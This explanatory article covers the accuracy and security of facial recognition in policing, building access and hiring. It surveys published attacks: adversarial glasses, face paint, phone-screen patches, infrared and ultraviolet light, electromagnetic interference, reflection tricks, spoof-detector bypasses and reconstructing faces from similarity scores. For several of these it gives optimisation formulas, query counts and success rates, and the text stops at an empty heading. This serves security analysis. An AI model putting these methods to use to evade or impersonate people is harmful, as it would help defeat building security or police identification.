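# Security risks of facial recognition in policing, building access and hiring, and who is responsible when it is manipulated

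## How a face recognition system reaches a decision, and who controls each step

Facial recognition software identifies a person from an image of their face. It turns the face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to lists made from other photographs. Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic system about fifty years ago for his doctoral thesis. It located landmarks such as the corners of the mouth and compared their positions. Since the mid-2010s, developers have relied on large neural networks, which learn to tell faces apart by training on huge collections of photographs. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a policy report from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that 131 million Americans use the technology every day for purposes such as unlocking a phone, and that ten percent of US police departments use it.

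A face recognition system can give a wrong answer by accident, because two strangers look alike or a picture is poor, or because somebody deliberately caused the error. An attacker can change the face that the camera records, the photographs on file, or the model, the neural network at the centre of the system. Impersonation makes the system take one person for another, and evasion stops it from recognising somebody. Accidents have caused most of the recorded harm so far, including at least nine wrongful arrests that the Federation of American Scientists had counted in the United States by March 2026.

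People use "facial recognition" for several tasks with quite different risks. Verification is a one-to-one check that a person is who they claim to be. Identification is a one-to-many search that compares one face, the probe, with a stored set of faces, the gallery. Face analysis infers traits such as emotion or personality from a face and does not establish identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known tests in the field, separates recognition from analysis. Its *Face Technology Evaluations* page lists identity tests under one programme, FRTE, and tests of image processing and analysis under another, FATE.

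Police mostly use identification, since an investigator with a picture of a suspect usually has no name to check it against. A border gate uses verification to compare the traveller's face with the passport photograph. A building entrance may use either. If employees tap a badge, the system needs only a one-to-one check, but if the door opens to a face alone, the system has to search the gallery of everyone with permission to enter. Recruiters use verification to check that the applicant on a video call matches an identity document, and some have used face analysis to score recorded interviews.

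### From a face to a list of numbers

The first step is to capture an image of the face. At a gate, the operator controls the lighting and has the traveller face forward at a known distance. A detective has to use whatever frame a shop camera recorded, which may show a man in a hood looking at the floor. Much of the difference in reliability between the two uses arises at this step, before any recognition software runs. Capture is also the easiest step for outsiders to interfere with. In a presentation attack, somebody shows the camera something false, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a screen. In an injection attack, somebody feeds false images into the system in place of the camera's.

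Next, face detection software finds the region of the picture that contains a face, crops it, and usually rotates and scales it so that the eyes fall in standard positions. If detection fails, no later step runs, so a person the detector misses evades the system without having to defeat the part that recognises people.

Many systems next run a liveness check, a test of whether a living person is in front of the camera. The test may measure depth, distinguish the texture of skin from that of paper or glass, or prompt the person to turn their head. Doors, phones and remote identity checks can all include one. A police search of a still picture generally cannot, because the person in the picture is no longer in front of the camera.

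The cropped face then goes into the model, which returns an embedding, or template, a list of typically several hundred numbers. The model learns how to produce these numbers during training, rather than following a rule that someone wrote. Developers run pairs of photographs through it and adjust its parameters (tens of millions in most publicly available systems) so that the two embeddings become more alike if the photographs show the same person and less alike if they don't. The trained model also works on faces that were absent from its training data, so a police force or an employer can use it on people the developer has never heard of.

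Training data affect a system's security as well as its accuracy. Academic developers have used collections such as MS-Celeb-1M, which has ten million images of about 100,000 public figures. Commercial developers generally do not give details of their training data, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. Collections of this size are hard to audit even for the people who hold them.

At enrolment, when a person is added to the gallery, the same model converts their photograph into an embedding, which the system stores. A fault in the model can therefore affect both embeddings in every later comparison.

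### Scores, thresholds and probabilities

To compare two embeddings, a and b, most current systems compute their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, pictured as arrows from a common origin. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the two-number embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0. Many leading systems scale every embedding to length 1, so the denominator drops out. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) express the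 same calculation as a cosine distance, 1 − a · b, which is small when the similarity is high.

The number that comes out is the similarity score. The system declares a match when the score is above a chosen value, the threshold. Two error rates describe how well a given threshold, t, works:

FMR(t) = (pairs of different people that score above t) / (all pairs of different people)

FNMR(t) = (pairs of the same person that score at or below t) / (all pairs of the same person)

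Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate (FMR) but raises the false non-match rate (FNMR), and lowering it does the reverse. Which error matters more depends on the use. At a laboratory door, a false match lets an intruder in, while a false non-match keeps out a scientist who should have access.

A similarity score of 0.8 describes an angle, so it does not mean there is a four in five chance that the two pictures show the same person. Commercial products obscure this by converting the similarity into a "confidence" between 0 and 1, or a percentage. Paik and colleagues observe that providers do not publish the conversion formula, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that the reported confidence may not correspond to the true probability that the match is right.

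A dispute over Amazon's Rekognition service shows why the confidence threshold matters. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the software to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, which suited tasks like finding celebrities on social media, and that its documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. It also said the make-up of the mugshot set might have skewed the results. The ACLU answered that a product is dangerous if it is inaccurate at its default setting and comes with little guidance for users. Both sides had a point, but a police officer who sees "80%" on a screen is unlikely to realize that the setting was meant for tasks like finding celebrities.

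### The arithmetic of a search

Verification involves one comparison. Identification commonly repeats it for every face in the gallery, and each repetition is another opportunity for a false match. Suppose a system has an FMR of one in a million, which sounds very safe, and searches a gallery of a million strangers, with the right person absent. The expected number of false matches is the gallery size, N, times the FMR, which comes to one. The chance of at least one is

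1 − (1 − FMR)^N

since (1 − FMR) is the chance that a single comparison correctly finds no match, and all N comparisons have to do so. With these numbers the answer is about 63%. With a gallery of 1,000 employees it is 0.1%, and with 100,000 people about 9.5%. With 12 million, a search should produce about a dozen false matches, and it is all but certain to produce one. The formula assumes that every comparison carries the same risk independently of the others. Real galleries contain relatives and other look-alikes, so it is a guide to scale and no more.

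The same arithmetic shows why a score cannot determine how likely a match is to be correct. This example uses the same million-face gallery and generously assumes that the system never misses a true match. If the person in the probe picture is certainly in the gallery, a search yields on average one true match and one false match, so a match has about an even chance of being correct. If there is only a one in ten chance that the person is in the gallery, a search yields on average 0.1 true matches and one false match, so about 9% of matches are correct. The model, threshold and FMR are the same in both cases. Only the probability that the person is in the gallery differs, and the software does not have that information.

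Operators of large galleries can respond with a far stricter threshold if the model is accurate enough to work with one. Many police searches use no threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) calls a search with a threshold above zero "identification" and a search with a threshold of zero "investigation", where the system returns a fixed number of candidates for a person to examine. The software sorts the whole gallery by score and returns the top ten or fifty, whether or not the right person is in the gallery. Enlarging the gallery makes the best-scoring stranger look more like the probe, because the software has more strangers to choose from.

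The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the US scientific advisory body, points out that a search cannot falsely match someone who is not in the gallery, and that police mugshot galleries over-represent heavily policed groups. US police forces do not remove mugshots when prosecutors drop a case or a court acquits the defendant. An innocent person who was once arrested therefore risks a false match in every later search.

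Human review is supposed to catch these errors. An investigator looks at the candidates, or a guard looks at the screen, and decides whether the faces match. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that this is enough, because the software is often more accurate than people and makes its mistakes on hard cases that people also struggle with. Searches make review harder still, because they return false candidates that were among the most similar faces out of perhaps a million. After the review, if there is one, somebody acts on the result by opening an inquiry or turning down an applicant. At an unattended door or gate, the lock releases automatically when the score crosses the threshold.

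### What the NIST figures measure

NIST tests developers' algorithms on large collections of unpublished photographs, which makes it hard for developers to tune their products to the test. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best performer as of 30 March 2026 misses about one in 500 true matches between mugshots with the threshold set for an FMR of one in a million. An ordinary product does less well. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a trade-press report from March 2026, describes a newcomer ranked just above the middle of more than 350 algorithms. In its best category, border photographs, it missed roughly one true match in 93 (an FNMR of 0.0108) at the same FMR.

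For searches, NIST reports a false positive identification rate, the share of searches for absent people that return a match, and a false negative identification rate, the share of searches that miss somebody who is present. The best system in the 2025 results, searching 1.6 million mugshots, had a false positive rate of 0.3% and a false negative rate of 0.05%. By the formula above, that false positive rate implies an FMR of around one in 500 million per comparison, which gives an idea of how strict a threshold the leading models can now use. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier of identity systems, announced in August that it had ranked first in NIST's largest search, of 12 million people, and had cut its errors on border searches against visa photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement is marketing and gives rankings without error rates.

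NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes the low error rates it reports to "mostly excellent" mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. When the probe comes from a kiosk and the gallery consists of visa photographs, the leading mugshot system misses about one true match in 30, compared with one in 500 on mugshots. Even these conditions are fairly favorable. No comparable figure exists for surveillance pictures, because nobody has a large collection of them with known identities. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that errors under poor conditions may be many orders of magnitude more common than in a controlled one-to-one check.

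The FMR also varies between demographic groups. In the March 2025 results, the top performer falsely matched Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000 comparisons and West African women over 65 about once in 50. At the higher rate, a search of 100 such women should produce about two false matches. Estimates for small groups are noisy, and wrongly labelled photographs can inflate them. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading vendor, told the Federation that his company sees differences between racial groups of only about 1.5 times in practice. NIST found a much larger difference in over a billion comparisons: on average across the ten best systems, the false match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reported in September that the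 top-ranked systems had changed but the disparities remained.

Participation in NIST's tests is voluntary, so a product on sale may contain an algorithm that NIST has never examined. NIST now requires developers to reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one verification before they can enter the search test, as Singal (2026) reported in October in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.

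All of these figures measure accidental error. The FMR is the success rate of a "zero-effort impostor", the standards' term for someone who presents their own face and hopes it matches. Paik and colleagues call this the weakest possible adversary. Using faces made for the purpose and between 5 and 30 attempts, they raised the rate of successful impersonation to as much as 9.5 times what the FMR would predict. The absolute numbers stay small. At an FMR of one in 100,000, thirty ordinary attempts succeed about 0.03% of the time, and 9.5 times that is still under 0.3%. But a published FMR does not account for this increase, so buyers are wrong to read "one in a million" as a measure of security against attack.

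### Who controls each step

Several parties contribute to each result. The developer makes the model, the integrator builds it into a product such as a door terminal or an interview platform, and the deployer uses the product on people. Someone also stores the photographs, and someone may review the matches. Each party controls some steps and has to trust the others with the rest, and an attacker can target any of them. The attacks in the table include morphs and backdoors. A morph is one photograph blended from two people's faces, which can match both. A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that causes errors only for chosen people or when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. A compromised model is one whose training data or weights (its learned parameters) have been altered by an attacker.

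| Step | Who usually controls it | Where an attacker could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Developer | Altering training data or weights, for example to plant a backdoor |
| Capture | Deployer at a door or gate; the applicant in a remote interview; often a shop or other camera owner in a police case | Presentation attack; injection attack |
| Face detection | Developer, with settings by the integrator | Disguise that keeps the software from finding a face |
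| Liveness check | Integrator, sometimes with a separate supplier's software | A mask or screen that passes as a live face; injection behind the camera |
| Embedding | Developer, often on its own servers | A face image that yields an embedding close to another person's; a compromised model |
| Stored photographs | Keeper of the photographs: police force, passport authority, employer or developer | Morph submitted at enrolment; swapped or wrongly labelled pictures |
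| Comparison and threshold | Developer supplies the score and a default; integrator or deployer chooses the setting | Repeated attempts; an insider who lowers the threshold |
| Human review | Investigator, guard or recruiter | A false image good enough to convince the reviewer as well |
| Action | Deployer | Tampering with the signal to the lock or with the record of the result |

One company can hold several of these roles. Clearview AI, whose software is among the most widely used by US police, both develops the model and keeps the photographs. It collects pictures from the internet without asking the people in them. The National Academies put its gallery at more than 30 billion images in 2024, and the company has since claimed more than 70 billion. A police force that searches this gallery chooses the probe, reviews the candidates and decides whom to visit, but it doesn't control the model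 or the pictures.

Deployers who rent recognition as an online service are in a similar position. Paik and colleagues describe how services such as Rekognition work: the provider computes the embeddings, can store the enrolled faces on its own servers and offers preset thresholds, while the customer sends in pictures and receives a score. The dispute between Amazon and the ACLU was in effect about the threshold row of the table, because Amazon had set the default and expected its customers to choose a different threshold. Customers have no setting to change in the embedding row. If somebody has altered the provider's model, the customer still receives only a number between 0 and 1, in the same format as before.

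## Attacks at the camera: glasses, make-up, light and reflections

An attacker at the camera changes only the image it records, not the model, the gallery or the threshold. The oldest methods are holding up a photograph of somebody else and covering one's own face. Researchers have also studied a subtler method, the adversarial example, which is an input with a small change calculated to make a neural network give a wrong answer. With a face model, the change moves the embedding towards that of a chosen person (impersonation) or away from the attacker's own (evasion).

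Evading facial recognition can require more than hiding one's face. *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes venue gates that open only after the software has detected a face and found no match on a list of banned people. A banned visitor in a mask stays outside because the software detects no face. To get in, they need the software to detect their face without matching it to the list.

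### How a small change moves an embedding

Changes to a picture that are too slight for a person to notice can alter a face model's output. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), give two explanations from the literature. One is that each unit in the network adds up weighted inputs, so thousands of slight changes that all push the sum the same way can alter the output a great deal. A colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels, the input size of several well-known face models, has 37,632 numbers that can be changed. The other explanation is that training leaves blind spots, since even a huge collection of photographs covers few of the possible pictures.

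In terms of the cosine similarity that most systems compute, the attacker's problem is:

Impersonation: choose r to maximise cos(f(x + r), e_target)

Evasion: choose r to minimise cos(f(x + r), e_self)

Here x is the picture of the attacker's face, r is the change to it, and f is the model, so f(x + r) is the embedding of the changed picture. e_target is the stored embedding of the person the attacker wants to pass for, and e_self is the attacker's own. The attacker must also keep r within limits, such as a tiny change to each pixel, or any change inside the outline of a pair of glasses. Someone who has the model can calculate how the similarity responds to each pixel, adjust the pixels slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and repeat.

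Neither attack succeeds until the score crosses the threshold. Suppose two pictures of one person usually score 0.7, two strangers score 0.1, and the threshold is 0.4. Evasion then has to lower the score by 0.3, and impersonation has to raise it by slightly more than 0.3. If the operator moves the threshold to 0.5, evasion needs only 0.2 and impersonation needs over 0.4. A stricter threshold therefore makes impersonation harder and evasion easier. Evasion is generally easier anyway, because the embedding can move in any direction away from the wearer, while impersonation has to bring it close to one particular person.

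### The printed glasses of 2016

Sharif and colleagues first altered digital images. When they could change any pixel of the face, every attempt at evasion and impersonation succeeded, with changes that averaged 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 255. Nobody could reproduce such small changes on a real face. Printing a pattern and scanning it back in produced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than ten times the average change.

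The researchers therefore confined the change to the frames of a pair of glasses, about 6.5% of the picture, and allowed much bolder colours there. They also rewrote the objective to suit a physical object:

minimise over r: Σ L(f(x + r), target) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

Their models were classifiers, which pick one name from a fixed list, so the loss L replaces the cosine. It is low when the model assigns the picture to the target. The sum runs over photographs of the wearer in slightly different poses, so that the pattern does not depend on one exact view. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low makes the pattern smooth, which helps because cameras capture abrupt colour changes badly. NPS, the non-printability score, is high for colours the printer cannot reproduce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight these two penalties.

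Three of the researchers then wore the printed frames in front of a camera, at a fixed distance, in a room without outside windows. They attacked two models, one that recognised 10 people and one that recognised 143. Evasion worked in 80% to 100% of the pictures, though one wearer needed larger frames against one of the models. The success of impersonation depended heavily on who was imitating whom. It worked every time for two of the six pairings, about 88% of the time for another two, and about 16% of the time for the remaining two.

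Sharif and colleagues remark that a 16% success rate might be enough at a door that allows unlimited attempts. But when they applied the kind of threshold an operator would use against ordinary impostors, those two wearers never got through, so more attempts of the same kind would probably not have helped. The other four pairings still succeeded in 48% to 100% of pictures.

These results are for a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows every parameter of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit pictures and see the results. Sharif and colleagues also tried a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial online service that they had trained to recognise ten people. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the attacker and target. However, they submitted digitally altered pictures and never printed those glasses.

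### What a real camera adds

The glasses show most of the difficulties of a physical attack. The pattern shifts and distorts when the wearer turns their head, and the printer, daylight and the camera's own processing all alter its colours. Attackers can prepare for some of this by calculating a pattern that works on average over many simulated angles and lighting conditions, but such a pattern is usually less effective under any particular set of conditions. An attacker who can reach the part of the system behind the camera can avoid all of these problems by injecting a false image there.

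An attacker who does not know the target model usually calculates the pattern on publicly available models and hopes that it also works on the target. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing the robustness of face recognition, found that accurate knowledge of the target's network design helps a black-box attacker significantly more than knowledge of its training data. An attacker who can read the system's similarity scores can instead build a face from them.

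### Face paint and phone screens

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) searched for patterns simple enough to paint on a face by hand. They used only stripes and chevrons, varying the width, angle and colours, and looked for a single pattern that would hide any face from any facial recognition model. The Luxembourg Army funded the work, which the researchers present as protection for people at protests and parades.

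The strongest calculated pattern cut the average accuracy of ten open models to 26% on photographs to which an image generator had added the paint. The researchers then painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs, in five poses and at two distances. Average accuracy was 99.5% without paint, 94.9% with a random pattern and 80.2% with the strongest calculated one, a much smaller drop than with the simulated paint.

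Individual models also varied widely around the average. One older model, FaceNet, fell to 49%, while the largest conventional network in the test stayed at 95% and the three transformers, a newer type of network, at 91% to 94%. Lighting was good and constant, and each person's photographs came from a single day, which made the models' task easier than it would be on a street. The researchers also think that searches of very large galleries could be more vulnerable. Several volunteers reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint, but this is anecdotal and is the study's only evidence from a deployed product. Face ID may have a strict threshold, as the researchers suggest, or one of its other checks may have rejected the painted face. The researchers concede that covering the face is usually simpler and gives stronger anonymity.

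The best recent evidence against a camera on sale comes from Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*. They displayed the pattern on a phone, which the person held near their mouth. To make it transfer, they calculated each pattern on three open models at once:

minimise over p: Σᵢ cos(fᵢ(A(x, p)), fᵢ(x))

Here p is the patch, A(x, p) is the face with the patch on it, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the three models. A patch that works on all three is more likely to work on a fourth, which in this case was a commercial recognition camera whose software the researchers could not inspect.

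Five volunteers each tried five personal patches, five times per patch, for a total of 125 trials per method. The camera failed to give the right identity in 56% of trials with a smoothed version of the pattern and in 48% without smoothing. Patches from earlier research, displayed on the phone in the same way, caused failures in 24% to 28% of trials. A blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, so the failures were not just due to the phone covering the chin.

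The sample was only five people, and the effect varied between systems. On the open model MobileFaceNet, the similarity between the patched and the clean picture fell to about 0.15, but on Face++ it stayed above 0.75. The researchers did not test proprietary defences. They have shared their findings with the camera's manufacturer. Their attack achieves only evasion, which at an office door would lock an employee out. The result therefore matters more for surveillance cameras and for gates with a list of banned people.

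### Light that people cannot see

Camera sensors respond to some infrared light that people cannot see. Wang and colleagues fitted a small infrared laser into a pair of glasses and pointed it at the camera, which recorded rings and a bright blur over the face. At intermediate strength, the light changes the embedding enough to cause a wrong result. Weak light leaves the wearer recognisable, and very strong light hides the face from the detector.

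Finding the right power setting is hard without preparation. In preliminary tests on the open model FaceNet, five wearers each tried 190 settings, and on average only 18 let them evade recognition. Impersonating a chosen person worked even less often. With 15 wearers and five randomly chosen targets, under 1% of the combinations of wearer and setting worked for any target, and two of the targets were never matched. But when wearers only had to pass for anyone in a database of 1,000 people, all 15 succeeded at least once against the open model DeepFace. An intruder has this easier task at a door that searches a gallery, because it opens for any enrolled person.

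Wang and colleagues improved their chances of success by first simulating the laser on a computer to find which wearers resembled which targets and which settings to use. After this preparation, they report success rates of around 80% within about eight seconds. The full preparation requires the enrolled photographs, the model and the camera's specifications, which an insider might have but a stranger usually would not. They also report success against commercial models when the attacker has less of this information. The experiments took place in a laboratory, for a system in which the user stands 20 to 60 centimetres from the camera.

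Ultraviolet light can disguise a face in a similar way. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Angle Assault*, mounted ultraviolet emitters on a hat and used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error search by software, to choose their strength, wavelength and distance from the camera. They report that the hat works from several angles without access to the target model, and that it succeeds substantially more often than earlier attacks. Liu et al. (2025), in *ProjAttacker*, instead project a calculated pattern onto the face, allowing for how skin reflects light. Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that this requires a projector and controlled lighting, which an attacker in a public place seldom has.

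### Interference and reflections

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, attacked the camera's electronics with a loop of wire next to an unmodified Samsung phone. The interference disturbed the sensor and put faint vertical lines across the picture. They tested the attack on six open models and VeriLook, a commercial product, using 50 faces displayed on a laptop.

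The results varied widely. With the threshold set for an FMR of 0.1%, the FNMR of DINOv3, a general-purpose image model from Meta, rose from under 1% to 100%. VeriLook's rose from zero to 22%, and when it failed on a face, it failed in every frame. Two of the strongest open face models made no errors. The FNMR of the other three rose from 5% or 6% to about 8%, an increase well within the spread of the repeated measurements.

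Only the VeriLook figure bears on products, and it is rough. The researchers set the thresholds using 1,225 pairs of different people, so an FMR of 0.1% corresponds to about one falsely matched pair. They also compared frames within the same video clip, whereas a door system compares a new image with an enrolled photograph. The loop has to be within a few centimetres of the camera, so an attacker would need to reach the terminal and leave equipment on it.

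The same two researchers also devised an attack that needs no contact with the camera. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, adapted Pepper's Ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion in which a sheet of glass superimposes a reflection on the scene behind it. The camera looks through the glass at one face and records the reflection of another on top of it:

captured image = (1 − R) × face behind the glass + R × reflected face

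R is the share of light that the glass reflects. It was about 9% in the researchers' set-up, but a bright display can make up for this. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model. Because the picture mixes two people, the researchers tested the attack against software that detects morphs as well as recognition and spoof detection.

Their highest impersonation rate was 32.75% of frames, for the open model ArcFace at an FMR of 5%. Most of those frames matched a third person whose face was in neither picture. At that FMR, anyone compared with 98 strangers should match about five of them by chance, so the reflection may have contributed little. At an FMR of 1%, the share of frames that matched the intended target ranged from zero on two of the five open models to 7.3% on the most vulnerable. On that model, 27% of the video clips contained at least one accepted frame, which matters for a system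 that checks frames repeatedly. But an FMR of 1% is 10,000 times laxer than the one in a million used in the NIST figures for leading products, and the researchers did not test a commercial system.

### What spoof detection checks, and how laboratories test it

Many systems run liveness and spoof checks, known technically as presentation attack detection, before matching faces. Passive checks examine only the image, while active checks require the person to do something, such as blink. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical sequence in which the spoof detector runs first, a second model checks whether the picture is good enough to use, and the system compares faces last.

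The international standard for testing these checks is ISO/IEC 30107-3. Its main measures are:

APCER = (attacks that the detector accepts as genuine) / (all attacks)

BPCER = (genuine presentations that the detector rejects as attacks) / (all genuine presentations)

IAPAR = (impersonation attacks that the whole system accepts) / (all impersonation attacks)

Lowering one of the first two tends to raise the other, as with the FMR and FNMR. A detector that rejects everything has a perfect APCER but is useless. For a door, the most informative figure is the IAPAR, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, because the attacker has to get past both the spoof detector and the face matcher. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, publishes its own biometric test requirements and certifies face verification products.

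These rates depend on which attacks the laboratory tried. A low APCER for printed photographs and masks is not evidence that a system can resist a laser or a sheet of glass, and it may not hold even for photographs under unusual light. Cao and colleagues presented printed portraits to a widely used open spoof detector, which wrongly accepted 7% of them. When they shone light of a calculated colour on the prints, the detector accepted more than 96%, and 88% of attacks passed the whole sequence, including the match to the person in the portrait. The light and tripod cost less than $38. Finding colours that worked under varied conditions took an average of about 24,000 queries to the detector in simulation. A door terminal is unlikely to allow that many, although the researchers say that attackers could reuse some colours. The researchers took the photographs with a phone and ran open models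 on a computer, so the result does not show that a commercial terminal would fail.

The Ghost Attack's results against spoof detection are weaker than they look. The "live" faces in the experiment were photographs on a laptop screen, which a working detector should reject. The three detectors accepted 90% to 95% of these photographs as live with no reflection, and 80% to 96% of the strongest attack frames. For two of the three, adding the reflection lowered the acceptance rate. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that human subjects would not have changed their conclusions, but the test cannot show that the attack would defeat a detector that recognises ordinary screens.

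The four morph detectors missed between 16% and 61% of the attack frames at a setting meant to flag only 3% of genuine pictures by mistake. The detector that missed the most also missed every conventional digital morph in a comparison test, so its general weakness explains part of its failure here.

### Which attacks would get through at a real site

Most adversarial attacks have an advantage over a photograph or a mask because the person in front of the camera is alive, has real depth and can blink on request. Only the last three rows of the table are based on tests of spoof detectors. The others are inferred from what such detectors examine.

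| Attack | Systems on which it worked | Would spoof detection catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Printed glasses | Two models known to the attacker; Face++ with digital pictures only | Possibly: the face is live, but the print is flat |
| Face paint | Open models, some only slightly; anecdotal reports for Face ID | Probably not, unless the detector treats paint as suspicious |
| Patch on a phone | A commercial camera | Possibly: a lit screen covers part of the face |
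| Infrared or ultraviolet light | Open models in a laboratory for infrared, with commercial models also reported; unknown models for ultraviolet | Uncertain: the face is live, but the light is unusual |
| Electromagnetic interference | Some open models; VeriLook for about a fifth of faces | Uncertain: the fault arises in the camera, outside the standard's definition of a presentation attack |
| Reflection (Ghost Attack) | Open models at lax thresholds | Unclear, because the detectors also accepted plain screens |
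| Printed portrait under coloured light | Open models | Usually in normal light; rarely under the calculated colours |
| Three-dimensional printed mesh | Commercial spoof detectors, mobile systems and access control | Not in the reported tests |

The last row is the most worrying for building operators. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to prevent recognition, says that flat accessories tend to trigger spoof detection and work less well on commercial systems. Researchers responded by calculating three-dimensional surfaces for the face. The survey reports that in physical tests these evaded four commercial spoof detection services, two mobile systems and two access control systems. Borsukiewicz and colleagues note that such surfaces require specialised 3D printing and a precise fit, so they suit a determined intruder targeting a particular building better than a casual one.

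A guard would notice many of these attacks, so they are a greater risk at unattended doors. People in the industry surveyed by Cao and colleagues considered cheap, visible attacks a greater threat than sophisticated, invisible ones, and some said that simple attacks of this kind had already threatened commercial products. Limiting the number of attempts at an unattended entrance and alerting somebody after repeated failures would make most of these methods harder to use, since many work only some of the time or need adjustment in front of the camera.

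Police searches of recorded footage, by contrast, generally have no liveness check to defeat, but many have no threshold either, so a person trying to evade one has to drop off the list of candidates altogether. The accuracy figures for face paint do not measure whether it achieves this. A person whose painted face fails a one-to-one check may still look more like their own mugshot than anyone else's, and would then appear first on the list.

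## Faces built from a system's own similarity scores

An attacker who tries printed glasses or face paint on an unfamiliar system has to guess how it will respond. Many recognition services remove much of this guesswork by returning a similarity score with every comparison. An attacker who submits enough known faces and records the scores can work out roughly where a hidden face's embedding lies, then generate a picture that matches it. The attacker needs no photograph of the person and no copy of the model.

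### How scores locate a hidden face

Suppose that embeddings had three numbers instead of several hundred. The attacker has three reference faces whose embeddings are perpendicular to each other: q₁ = (1, 0, 0), q₂ = (0, 1, 0) and q₃ = (0, 0, 1). The system compares each of them with an enrolled face, whose embedding y is secret, and returns scores of 0.36, 0.48 and 0.80. These embeddings have length 1, so the cosine similarity is simply y · q, and each score is one coordinate of y:

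y = 0.36 q₁ + 0.48 q₂ + 0.80 q₃ = (0.36, 0.48, 0.80)

Geometrically, y is a point on the surface of a sphere. The first score confines it to a circle around q₁ and the second to a circle around q₂. The two circles cross at two points, and the third score shows which of them is y.

An attacker can often succeed with fewer scores. With only the first two scores, the best estimate of y is (0.36, 0.48, 0), which becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0) when scaled to length 1. The scaled estimate's similarity to y is 0.36 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.6, which passes a threshold of 0.5.

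Real embeddings often have 512 numbers. The reference faces don't have to be perpendicular, because each score gives one linear equation, and 512 independent equations determine 512 unknowns. In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) recovered the embeddings of 300 enrolled people in this way, all accurately enough to pass authentication. The systems they attacked always kept the stored embeddings encrypted but released the scores.

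With 100 perpendicular references in random directions, the expected similarity between the estimate and the true embedding is only about √(100/512), or 0.44. Face embeddings are spread unevenly over the sphere, so an attacker can get a closer estimate by choosing the directions in which they vary most.

### From 50,000 queries to 100

Early attackers changed a picture slightly, kept the change if the similarity score rose, and repeated the process. Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues (2021), in *Darker than Black-Box*, were the first to recover recognisable faces from scores alone without knowing anything about the model, but they needed about 50,000 queries. Few services would let a stranger make that many comparisons with one customer's face.

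Kim, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*, cut the number to 100 by fixing the reference faces in advance. Their method works because well-trained models arrange faces in much the same way, so two faces close together in one model are usually close in another. An attacker can therefore use a free, open model as a stand-in for the secret one. The attacker uses the scores to locate the hidden face among the stand-in's embeddings, and a second network, an inverse model, turns that location into a picture.

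This attack succeeded more than 20% of the time against Amazon Rekognition at its default confidence threshold of 80, but almost always failed at a threshold of 99. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) repeated it on a newer version of Rekognition in *Breaking High Confidence*, and between 0.14% and 0.33% of attempts reached 99. They then looked for where the method lost accuracy.

### Three sources of error

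For embeddings of length 1, cos(y, z) = 1 − ‖y − z‖²/2, where y is the hidden embedding, z is the embedding of the attacker's finished picture and ‖y − z‖ is the distance between them. A threshold is therefore a limit on how large that distance may be. Kim and colleagues split it into three parts:

‖y − z‖ ≤ model mismatch + missing directions + picture error

Model mismatch arises because the open model and the target do not arrange faces identically, and because the attacker has to estimate the cosine from a published "confidence". The researchers reduced it by having the target system compare the 100 reference faces with each other, which showed how its arrangement differed from the open model's. Missing directions are the part of y that 100 references cannot capture. The researchers reduced this part by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies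 most, to a large public collection of faces. Picture error arises when the inverse model draws a face whose embedding is slightly wrong, so they trained a more accurate inverse model.

In tests on open models, the 2024 method produced pictures with an average similarity of 0.33 to the target, below the 0.52 to 0.54 or so needed to match at a false match rate of one in a million. The average rose to 0.46 with no model mismatch, to 0.53 with a perfect inverse model as well, and to 0.64 with the best reference directions. On Rekognition, better reference faces helped most, raising success at a threshold of 99 from 0.33% to 47% on their own. Adding the correction for model mismatch raised it to 56%, and adding the new inverse model raised it to 92.8%.

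### Results at a threshold of 99

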